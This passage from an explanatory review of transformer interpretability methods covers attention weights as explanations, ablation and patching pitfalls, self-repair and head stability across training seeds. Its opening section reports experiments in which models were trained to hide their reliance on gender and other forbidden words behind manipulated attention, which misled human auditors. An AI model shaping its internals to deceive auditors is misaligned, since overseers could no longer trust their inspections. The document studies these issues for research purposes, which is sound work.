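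| Film review, BiLSTM | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |

In the first four rows, attention to the forbidden words almost vanished, but accuracy stayed well above the level the models reached without those words. The BiLSTM on film reviews is the exception, which Pruthi and colleagues tentatively attribute to its small size.

They also worked out how some of the models did it. The BiLSTM passed the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When they zeroed its remaining attention to pronouns, it still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases. A simpler model that couldn't pass information between words instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their tiny attention weights. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when they zeroed those weights.

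In another experiment, models had to output a sequence in reverse, so the researchers knew which input token each output depended on. Penalizing attention to that token during training reduced its share of attention from 94.1% to 0.01%, with accuracy at 99.8%. The workaround varied with the training seed. In some models attention moved one or two positions away, while in others it all went to the first position.

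The manipulation also fooled people. Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction of physician or surgeon. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with manipulated attention, even though both models relied on gender. Three people are too few to estimate how often the manipulation would fool auditors in general.

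### What carries over to transformers

For recurrent classifiers, these experiments showed that an attention heatmap doesn't reliably identify the words behind a prediction, although it is more reliable when each hidden state encodes only its own word. They also showed that researchers can deliberately train a model to produce misleading attention. They didn't establish how often ordinary training results in such attention, and the answer may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to train adversarial models for question answering and natural language inference failed to produce different attention weights.

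*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned models with a single attention mechanism. GPT-2 small has many attention heads, and nobody expects one head's pattern to explain the whole output. Pruthi's results for BERT show that a transformer's attention can be trained to mislead, but not what an individual head does in a model trained normally. For transformers, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether a head's pattern correctly predicts that head's effect.

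### Heads that attend to a name and work against it

The Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" and make the model less likely to output it. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge its predictions to avoid high loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more specific explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of sentences about two names.

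This mechanism is called copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict that "love" will come next because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On average this improves the model's predictions. In the sentence about Mary and John, the correct answer is a word that has already appeared, so the same mechanism lowers its logit.

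Heads 9.6 and 9.9 write "Mary" into the residual stream at the final position. Head 10.7, one layer later, attends to "Mary" because the residual stream there already favours that name. Its attention is therefore a consequence of the prediction, though someone who saw only the attention plot would probably take it for the cause.

McDougall and colleagues found evidence in head 10.7's weights as well as its behaviour. They calculated what the head would write if it attended to only one token, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also gave the head a query that represented a prediction of one token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was that same token. The match was much weaker when the query contained the token's input vector instead, so the head doesn't just match repeated words.

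They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The probabilities moved 23.1% as far as they did when the head's whole direct effect was replaced with its average, so they attribute 76.9% of what the head does to copy suppression. The rest remains unexplained, and they can't say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

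Four other heads in the same circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads, attend from the final token to the second "John" but help the model predict "Mary". Their output changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". An attention plot alone would suggest that the S-Inhibition Heads copy "John".

The circuit also contains induction heads, which normally continue a repeated sequence. Here, their output indicates that "John" has occurred before, and the S-Inhibition Heads use that signal. The attention pattern of the induction heads identifies them correctly, but the usual description of their function would be wrong in this task.

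### Choosing heads by pattern or by effect

The name task covers a few heads in one small model. A broader test would choose one set of heads by attention pattern and another by causal effect, then check whether the sets overlap. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) does this for in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model should continue with "Lima".

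Induction heads seem the obvious candidates for explaining how models learn from examples in a prompt, since they reuse what came earlier in the text. Researchers identify these heads by their attention patterns, usually on repeated sequences of random tokens, but identify function-vector heads by their effect on the output. To test for this effect, they copy a head's average output from prompts with good examples into a prompt with useless examples, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

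The induction heads and function-vector heads overlapped very little, and the function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers. In ablation tests, function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples. Choosing heads by the induction pattern would have missed most of the function-vector heads. The two types are somewhat related, however, because function-vector heads have relatively high induction scores and induction heads have relatively high function-vector scores.

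*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had earlier made the case for induction heads, but it measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. That isn't the same as learning a task from a few examples, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. Oddly, removing most of the other heads raised the score on this measure, apparently because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

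Even when an attention pattern correctly identifies what a head does, removing that head may have little effect on the model's output. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) selected the five heads with the strongest induction pattern in each of several models and compared ablating them with ablating matched random sets. In four models, removing the five heads alone affected the output. In GPT-2 medium and large, removing them had little effect because other heads compensated.

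Heads with a large effect on the output can also have attention patterns that reveal little about what they do. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in Pythia models by how much ablating each one changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, attended to the first token, a common attention sink. The analysis excluded heads that moved towards this pattern during the period it studied. That is reasonable for a study of how heads learn to attend to particular words, but the remaining heads can't be used to estimate how often attention patterns match effects on the output.

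Averages over many heads are even harder to interpret. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a model not to use a particular word and compared the cases where it obeyed with those where it failed. In the cases with the most failures, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These figures rule out a large overall shift of attention, but averaging would hide a difference in a few heads.

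### "Regulatory" heads in models of cells

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, with genes in place of words. Some researchers have used attention weights in such models to infer gene regulation, taking strong attention from one gene to another as evidence that one regulates the other.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, tested that inference. He ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then removed the best-matching heads and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes would change in activity after a given gene was suppressed. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen affected gene ranks above a randomly chosen unaffected one, so guessing gives 0.5.

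The intact model scored 0.704, and removing its five best-matching heads left the score unchanged. Removing the 50 best-matching heads lowered it to 0.701, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a tiny but highly significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

The ablation result may simply reflect which layer was scored. The baseline of 0.704 is exactly the score that layer 13's attention weights achieve by themselves. If the ablation tests also scored layer 13's attention, removing heads in later layers couldn't affect the result, which would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score unchanged. The signal that matches known regulation is concentrated in late layers, whereas random heads can come from any layer and so are more likely to affect layer 13. A fairer control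 would draw random heads from the same layers as the regulatory ones.

Kendiukhov's other evidence doesn't have this problem. Cell-to-cell variation in a gene's activity, computed without any model, predicted the affected genes with a score of 0.881. A combination of simple gene statistics reached 0.895, and adding attention weights lowered the score by 0.0004. Geneformer's attention matches known regulation to some extent, but it adds nothing to these statistics for predicting the affected genes.

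### What attention patterns are good for

Attention patterns are still useful in mechanistic interpretability because they are intermediate quantities that the model computes and uses. By contrast, a probe or a language model's description of a component comes from a second model, which can introduce its own errors. Patterns are also easy to collect, since one run of the model produces all of them. Wang and colleagues first saw that certain heads attended to "Mary", guessed that these heads copied names, and then designed tests of copying.

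A pattern can also correctly predict the direction of a head's effect. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 180 small transformers that could handle unfamiliar inputs by either a hierarchical rule or a linear one, and classified their heads by attention behaviour. Ablating attention made models with "violation-detecting" heads behave less hierarchically and models with "sign-matching" heads behave more hierarchically. Small models on an artificial task are a favourable setting, but the study shows that careful classification of patterns can agree with interventions across many trained models.

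A full account of a circuit also has to explain why its heads attend where they do. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, ACC++, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. It starts from one head attending to one token and splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components. It then splits each output along the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to, and treats each piece as a candidate signal. ACC++ estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight and removes those that contribute most until the weight falls below a threshold. It takes the removed signals as the explanation of the attention, then repeats the procedure for the heads that sent them.

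For the name task in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits have 85 nodes on average, compared with 205 for an earlier version of the method. They also differ from prompt to prompt, which averaging over all the prompts would hide. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depends heavily on which name comes first, while in Pythia-160M it depends more on details of wording.

Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe each signal in words, then tested whether the description fitted better than chance. A poor description can still pass this test. The share of signals whose descriptions passed was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

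ACC++ defines a cause as something that changes an attention weight, not necessarily the answer. Its tracing starts from components that directly affect the answer's logit, and Franco and colleagues found that removing some signals often affected performance on the name task. But a signal can fully account for a head's attention to "Mary" even if that head hardly affects the output.

An attention pattern is direct evidence of which positions a head reads from on a given input. It can also support a general description of how the head selects those positions, if the prompts distinguish between rival descriptions. Suppose a head at a quotation mark attends to the text just after an earlier quotation mark. It might be tracking quotations, or it might be an induction head, which attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. If researchers replace both quotation marks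 with the same ordinary word, the pattern should persist only if the head is an induction head. Repeated random tokens are a good test for induction because they contain no grammar or meaning that could explain the pattern instead.

Low attention weights can be more informative than high ones. A position with a weight of 0.001 needs a vector a hundred times as long to contribute as much as a position with a weight of 0.1. Vector lengths in BERT typically vary far less than that, although Pruthi's model with long pronoun vectors shows that training can increase them. A near-zero weight is therefore good evidence that a head takes little directly from that position. The head may still get the same information from another position, since a model can move information between positions. The BiLSTM, for example, moved gender information to the words around the pronouns.

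## Removing or replacing a head's output, and how such tests go wrong

In an ablation, researchers run a model twice on the same sentence, once normally and once with a head's output overwritten and all later components recomputed, and compare the two runs. The size of the effect depends on what they replace the output with.

### What to put in the head's place

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros and shows how the model behaves when the head contributes nothing. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts, which removes only what is particular to the current prompt. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different prompt and shows what happens when the head passes on information from that prompt instead.

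Suppose a head's output adds 1.4 to the logit difference on one sentence, while its average output would add 1.0 and its output from another sentence 0.3. If no later component reacts to the change, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.4, mean ablation by 0.4 and resample ablation by 1.1. The zero ablation result includes the 1.0 that the head adds in favor of "Mary" on average across prompts. Mean ablation leaves out this average, which can't explain how the model uses this particular sentence.

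The result of resample ablation also depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that results from single replacements varied too much to be reliable.

Researchers don't use the names of these tests consistently. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean-ablate" for making a head's attention weights equal across all the positions it can read. The head still outputs the average of the vectors for those positions, so this tests whether it matters where the head attends. A methods section that says only "mean ablation" could refer to this or to replacing the head's output with its mean.

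### Patching in both directions

Activation patching works like resample ablation, except that researchers pair the original, "clean" prompt with a "corrupted" one that changes the answer and as little else as possible. For the sentence about the drink, the corrupted prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". The two prompts should split into the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

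Copying a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean answer depends on that head. Copying it from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether the head's output is enough to bring the clean answer back. Researchers usually express the result of this second test as a share of the gap between the two runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

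If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 after patching the head, the patch recovers 2.1 of the 7-point gap between the runs, or 30%.

Corrupting a head's output and restoring it can give conflicting results, which Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 guide to activation patching explains with logic gates. Suppose two heads both write "Mary", and either is enough to produce the answer, as in an OR gate. Corrupting one head changes nothing, but restoring one brings back the answer. If the model needs both heads, as in an AND gate, corrupting either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Researchers who patch in only one direction will miss both heads in one of these cases.

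### Testing one connection

When researchers replace a head's whole output, they affect every later component that reads it. Path patching tests a single connection. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads in the name task are supposed to work by changing the queries of the Name Mover Heads. A path-patching test of that claim has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and store every head's output.
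2. Run the clean prompt with the S-Inhibition Head's corrupted output, hold the other heads at their clean values, and record the query that the Name Mover Head computes.
3. Run the clean prompt again, replace only that query, and let everything after it run normally.

Any change in the logit difference must then have come through the Name Mover Head's query. If researchers instead hold every other component fixed, the intervention can affect the output only directly. McGrath and colleagues call this the direct effect. In ordinary ablation, later components can change in response, and they call the result the total effect.

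A related method removes a head but keeps later attention patterns as they were. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used it to test whether specialised heads make language models worse at predicting human reading times. They ran each input once to record all the attention weights, then again with a head ablated and the other heads reusing the recorded weights. The ablation could still change later heads' value vectors, but not their attention patterns.

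Aoyama and Wilcox got similar results with ordinary ablation, so changes in later attention patterns seem to have mattered little for their question. Such changes would matter a lot in the name task, because fixing the attention patterns would stop the S-Inhibition Heads from redirecting the Name Mover Heads. That would hide most of the effect that Wang and colleagues attribute to the S-Inhibition Heads.

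### Zeroing the wrong numbers

All these tests assume that the code changes the intended head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows that a natural way to write the code fails to change that head.

In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers at each position. The model joins the numbers from a layer's twelve heads into one list of 768, starting with head 0's, then head 1's, and so on. It then multiplies this list by an output matrix. The result also has 768 numbers, but each is a weighted sum of the numbers from all twelve heads. Code that zeroes a slice of 64 numbers therefore runs without an error on either list, but it removes a single head's output only if applied before the multiplication.

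For example, a layer might have two heads that produce the numbers 2 and 3, and an output matrix that turns these into their sum and difference, 5 and −1. Removing head 0 correctly means setting the 2 to zero before the multiplication, which gives 3 and −3. Zeroing the first number after the multiplication gives 0 and −1, which is not the result of removing either head.

Huang found this mistake while auditing existing code, then measured its consequences in GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in both ways and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The two sets of effects correlated at only 0.057, and the five most important heads under one method were all different from the five under the other.

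The incorrect method also ranks some heads at the top, so readers can't detect the error from the ranking. Huang's code therefore includes automatic tests to check that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's numbers before the multiplication, and that the model's output returns exactly to normal once the intervention is switched off.

### When accuracy can't show the damage

Ablating a head that matters can also seem harmless because of how researchers score the answer. Huang compared the copying task with additions of two numbers from 1 to 20. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on the additions. On the copying task, an ablation lowers accuracy only if it makes another word more probable than the right one, and even halving the right word's probability may not do that.

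Log-probability is sensitive in both cases. For copying, it averaged −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. The model was therefore much less certain than its accuracy suggests, and removing a head could lower the probability substantially. For addition, the average was −7.44 nats, or about 0.06%, which can still fall.

Near-zero accuracy also limits *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which tests induction heads on sequences of random tokens. The intact Pythia 1B predicted the right token in 4.05% of 2,000 sequences (81 correct answers), and OLMo 1B, an open model of similar size, in 1.00% (20 correct answers). Removing three heads left Pythia 1B with about five correct answers and OLMo 1B with one. This is good evidence that those heads matter on this test, but once accuracy is that close to zero, the test can't show whether other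 heads matter too.

### Comparing five heads with a thousand random sets

Even with correct code and a sensitive score, some heads will rank highest by chance. Huang therefore split the 200 copying examples in half, used one half to pick the five heads with the largest effects, and measured their effects on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

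Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 that matched the selected five in the number of heads in each layer. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small and for DistilGPT2, a related model with six layers instead of twelve. Effects are in nats, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between incorrect and correct ablation | 0.057 | 0.001 |
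| Copying accuracy | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Effect of the five selected heads, on new examples | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random sets | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Effect of random sets from the same layers | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Selected heads: effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random sets: effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

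An effect of 0.412 nats means removing one of the selected heads typically lowers the probability of the right word by about a third, compared with 3% for a random head. None of the 1,000 control sets of either kind had an effect this large. The p-value of 0.001 is the lowest possible with 1,000 draws.

These figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang built the control sets from the 144 effects already measured, which avoided new runs. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when all five heads are missing at once.

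It is much less certain that the five heads are specific to copying. To test this, Huang subtracted the effect of removing the heads on addition from the effect on copying. In GPT-2 small the difference was 0.139 nats. This implies that removing the heads also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by 0.273 nats, even though the model can't do addition. The difference was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not convincingly (p = 0.078). It shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274) in a single larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result.

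A real difference should usually become clearer with more data, but this one faded. Removing these heads may disrupt the model in general. Their positions also suggest this, since three are in the first layer and one is in the second. First-layer heads can't be induction heads, which depend on an earlier head's output, but they may supply something that later layers need for almost any text.

In DistilGPT2, zeroing the selected heads did affect copying more than addition (p = 0.001). But it's unclear how well the effects on the two tasks can be compared in nats, because the models start from a probability of around 40% on one task and below 0.1% on the other. Huang tested only these two closely related models, using one split of the examples and zero ablation, and does not claim that the heads "compute induction".

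### Why removing an important head may change little

When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads, other heads compensated, which the researchers called Backup Name Mover Heads. Later research found similar compensation, or self-repair, well beyond the name task.

McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole attention layer at a time and measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

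Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn to compensate for missing parts because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. Its size varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

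Part of this self-repair comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream, not from other heads or layers compensating. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number, which enlarges the remaining contributions to the logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation enlarges the remaining contributions by 2%. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

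Heads can also share a task, so that when one is removed the others still do it. Xu trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in a story, and identified four heads in its first layer that attend to the code word. The intact model scored 84.3%. Without one of the four heads it scored 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% or 59.6%, depending on which was missing. Without all four, it scored 15.1%, whereas removing four other heads from the same layer gave a score of 84.7%. The four separate losses add up to 37 percentage points, but the joint loss was 69. Someone who tested only single heads might well have dismissed two or three of them.

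Self-repair does limited damage to circuit research because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. Heads near the threshold for inclusion are more likely to be misclassified. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that GPT-2 medium and large compensate for missing induction heads, so Rushing and Nanda's impression that models don't do this can't be true of every model.

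### Why removing an unimportant head may change a lot

A head that writes the same vector on every prompt carries no information about the prompt, but later layers may rely on that vector because it was always present during training. Zero ablation removes the vector and can badly damage the model's output, while mean ablation leaves the output unchanged. The early heads that Huang identified may partly fit this description, and mean ablation would have been a useful check.

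Zeroing also strongly affects the length of the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda found that, on the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, zero ablation increased the final rescaling every time, mean ablation 98.75% of the time and resample ablation 90.66% of the time. For another head, in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

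Mean and resample ablation can still put the model in a state that no actual input would produce. Each component's replacement value may be realistic on its own, but the combination of values across the model may not be. A large effect could then reflect the model's response to that unrealistic combination.

In activation patching, the choice of corrupted prompt and score can also change which heads appear important. Zhang and Nanda compared several options in 2023 and found that they could lead to different conclusions about the same model. The example sentence shows one reason. If the corrupted prompt only replaces the second "John" with "Mary", the two prompts are identical up to the comma, and so are every head's outputs at those positions. Patching a head there has no effect, even if the head is essential for storing the two names. If the corrupted prompt uses different names throughout,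 the same test can detect that head.

The choice of score can even reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 50% and "John" 1.5%. Head A adds 1 to both names' logits, while head B adds 0.3 to Mary's and subtracts 0.3 from John's. Without A, the logit difference stays the same but the probability of "Mary" falls to 27%. Without B, the logit difference falls by 0.6 but the probability of "Mary" falls only to 42%. A is more important for producing "Mary" at all, and B is more important for choosing between the two names.

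### When one control set isn't enough

The effect of removing a random control set varies too. Xu chose heads by how strongly they showed the induction pattern, removed them together, and compared the result with removing a random set of the same size from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, a loose threshold selected eleven heads. Removing them lowered accuracy from 4.05% to zero, while removing the random set raised it to 36.05%.

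Xu then repeated the control with eight new random sets in each of three models. The third model, OLMoE, has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

| Model | Intact model | First random set | Mean of eight more sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
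| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

In OLMo 1B, any of the nine sets would have led to the same conclusion. In Pythia 1B, a researcher who drew only the set that scored 0.65% would have reported that random heads matter almost as much as the selected ones. One who drew only the first set would have reported that removing random heads greatly improves the model. Xu removed several suspected heads separately but couldn't find out why accuracy rose so much.

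Xu recommends at least five random sets when the control's effect is large or in an unexpected direction, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a single result close to the intact model's score doesn't show that other random sets would give the same result. For the stricter selection of three heads in Pythia 1B, the control score of 4.40% comes from one random set, and results from the larger control sets varied most in this model.

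Some of Xu's control sets may also not match the selected heads in number. In each of the three models, the control score for the three or four induction heads is identical to the control score for a separate group of eight or nine heads. Xu may have reused the same control results, in which case at least one of the two comparisons used a control set of the wrong size.

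## Retraining with a new seed: attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features

Wang and colleagues' findings about head 9.9 all concern the one copy of GPT-2 small that OpenAI released. If OpenAI retrained the model from a different seed, the new copy would probably predict text about as well, but its head 9.9 would probably do something else.

### Why head numbers don't carry over

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and the layer adds up their outputs. Swapping all the weights of heads 9.9 and 9.2 in GPT-2 small would leave the model's output unchanged for every input, but the head that copies names would now be 9.2 instead of 9.9. Nothing in training favours any of the 479,001,600 possible orderings of a layer's twelve heads. Layer numbers carry more information, since a layer can use only what earlier layers have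 written.

Comparing the heads' weights number by number doesn't work either. A head's output depends on its value and output matrices only through their product. Multiplying the value matrix by an invertible matrix and the output matrix by the inverse changes the individual numbers but not the product. Two heads can therefore do the same thing with weights that look unrelated.

Comparing two training runs requires a quantity that means the same thing in both. Attention weights can be compared because both models read the same tokens. For example, the weight from the seventth token to the third means the same thing in both models, even if the heads being compared have different index numbers.

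### What counts as the same mechanism

Even with a quantity that can be compared across models, it isn't obvious what two models must have in common to share a mechanism. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott borrows an approach from neurophysiology, where researchers compare types of cell by function, connections or timing of activity, even though no two brains have the same cells. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence between models, which the table illustrates with induction heads.

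| Correspondence | What the two models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both models have heads that continue repeated sequences |
| Positional | The layer, counted from the start or as a share of the depth | In both, these heads sit about halfway through the model |
| Developmental | When the component appears in training | Both models acquire them after about 2 billion tokens |
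| Relational | How the component interacts with others | In both, they use the output of a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | In both, the heads' weights lie in the same region |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other four kinds as additional evidence. According to Trott, earlier research supports all but the last kind for induction heads, although relational correspondence holds by definition. A claim that a circuit is universal can hold in one respect and fail in another, so it is vague until its author specifies the respect.

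### Matching heads by their attention patterns

Bali and colleagues measured how closely attention heads match across training seeds. They trained 1,210 models across 26 architectures. Twenty-four of the architectures had two, four or eight layers, and varied in optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), in the number of heads per layer (8 or 16) and in whether they had feed-forward layers. They trained each of these 50 times. The other two architectures used the twelve-layer design of GPT-2 small, each with a different optimizer, and they trained each of those five times.

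The comparison starts with one model and one of its heads, i. For every head j in the same layer of a second model, it takes both heads' attention patterns on the same prompt and writes each out as one long list of numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have no nonzero entries in the same places. If Aᵢ(p) and Bⱼ(p) are the two lists for prompt p, then

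sᵢⱼ = average over prompts p of cos(Aᵢ(p), Bⱼ(p))

stability of head i = average over the other models of maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Suppose a head's average similarities to the heads in a second model's layer are 0.55, 0.91 and 0.62, and its highest against a third model is 0.85. Its stability is the average of 0.91 and 0.85, or 0.88. Taking the best match avoids relying on head numbers, which are arbitrary.

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, about 0.70 in the fifth, and higher again towards the end. The dip was deeper in models with more layers. Middle-layer heads sometimes had their best match in a neighbouring layer, but allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so heads changing layers between seeds doesn't fully explain the dip.

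A score of 1.0 doesn't necessarily mean that training reproduces each head individually, because several heads may share the same match. If all eight heads in a layer had the same pattern, they would all score 1.0 against any model with one such head in that layer. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a layer resemble each other more in early and late layers than in middle layers. The dip could therefore partly reflect greater variety in the middle layers, where a good match is less likely to occur by chance. Comparing the best match with the average match would help separate the two explanations.

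Attention sinks can also inflate the score. If two heads each give 0.9 of their attention to the first token and the remaining 0.1 to different tokens, the cosine similarity of their attention weights is 0.99. But the first token may contribute almost nothing to either head's output, in which case the two outputs come almost entirely from different tokens.

Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which the team attributes to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. Part of the fall may come from the similarity measure. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same attention pattern there. If one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous token, their patterns match only at the first token. Their similarity is therefore 1/n for a prompt of n tokens, which is 0.2 at 5 tokens and 0.02 at 50.

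More basically, the measure compares only where heads read, so it can't show that two matched heads write the same thing. For example, a Name Mover Head could match a Negative Name Mover Head on the sentence about Mary and John. A poor match also doesn't prove that two models work differently, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained on brackets solved the same task with widely varying attention patterns.

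Bali and colleagues also found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.82 in the two versions of GPT-2 small. They trained half of the architectures with Adam and half with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW clearly improved stability in the eight- and twelve-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the models without them. The gain was small in shallower models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was usually almost the same with both optimizers, so similar perplexity doesn't mean that the heads are equally reproducible. AdamW is more common for large language models, so the results with Adam may overstate how unstable their heads are.

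### Are unstable heads the important ones?

Bali and colleagues also claim that in deeper layers, unstable heads matter more to the model than other heads in the same layer. If so, the heads most worth explaining would be the hardest to find again in another training run.

To test this, they took one model of each architecture, zero-ablated its heads one at a time and measured the increase in perplexity on 100 short prompts. Within each layer, they then correlated these increases with the heads' stability. A negative correlation means that unstable heads matter more. The overall trend was negative, but they describe the correlations as "small and somewhat noisy".

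With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level; with 16 heads, it must exceed about 0.50. A small correlation in one layer therefore can't be distinguished from zero. A trend that recurs across layers and architectures is better evidence, but it still rests on zero ablation, which can exaggerate a head's importance.

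Each correlation compares heads only with others in the same layer, so the correlations can't support the suggestion in the paper's conclusion that the most critical parts of a model may be the hardest to replicate. An unstable head in layer 7 could matter more than the other heads in layer 7 and still matter much less than a stable head in layer 1.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

Few research groups can afford to train a language model ten times, so most research on training seeds relies on models that others have released. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs of Pythia, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten seeds per size with the original runs. A new seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches, so these runs can't show which of the two causes a given difference.

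Models trained with different seeds generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For most of training, κ was about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that they give different answers 37.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement presumably comes from questions that models this small can only guess at.

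Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size (410M), were outliers. Their training loss spiked suddenly, and they ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher who picked just one of the ten 410M models at random would have a one-in-five chance of studying an abnormal run, and couldn't tell that its accuracy was unusual without the other nine.

Trott studied the nine new seeds of four of these sizes and found that previous-token heads appear at a predictable time in training but not in a predictable place. Trott scored each head by its average attention weight on the token just before the current one, across ten English stories. Trott then followed the highest score in each model through 16 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

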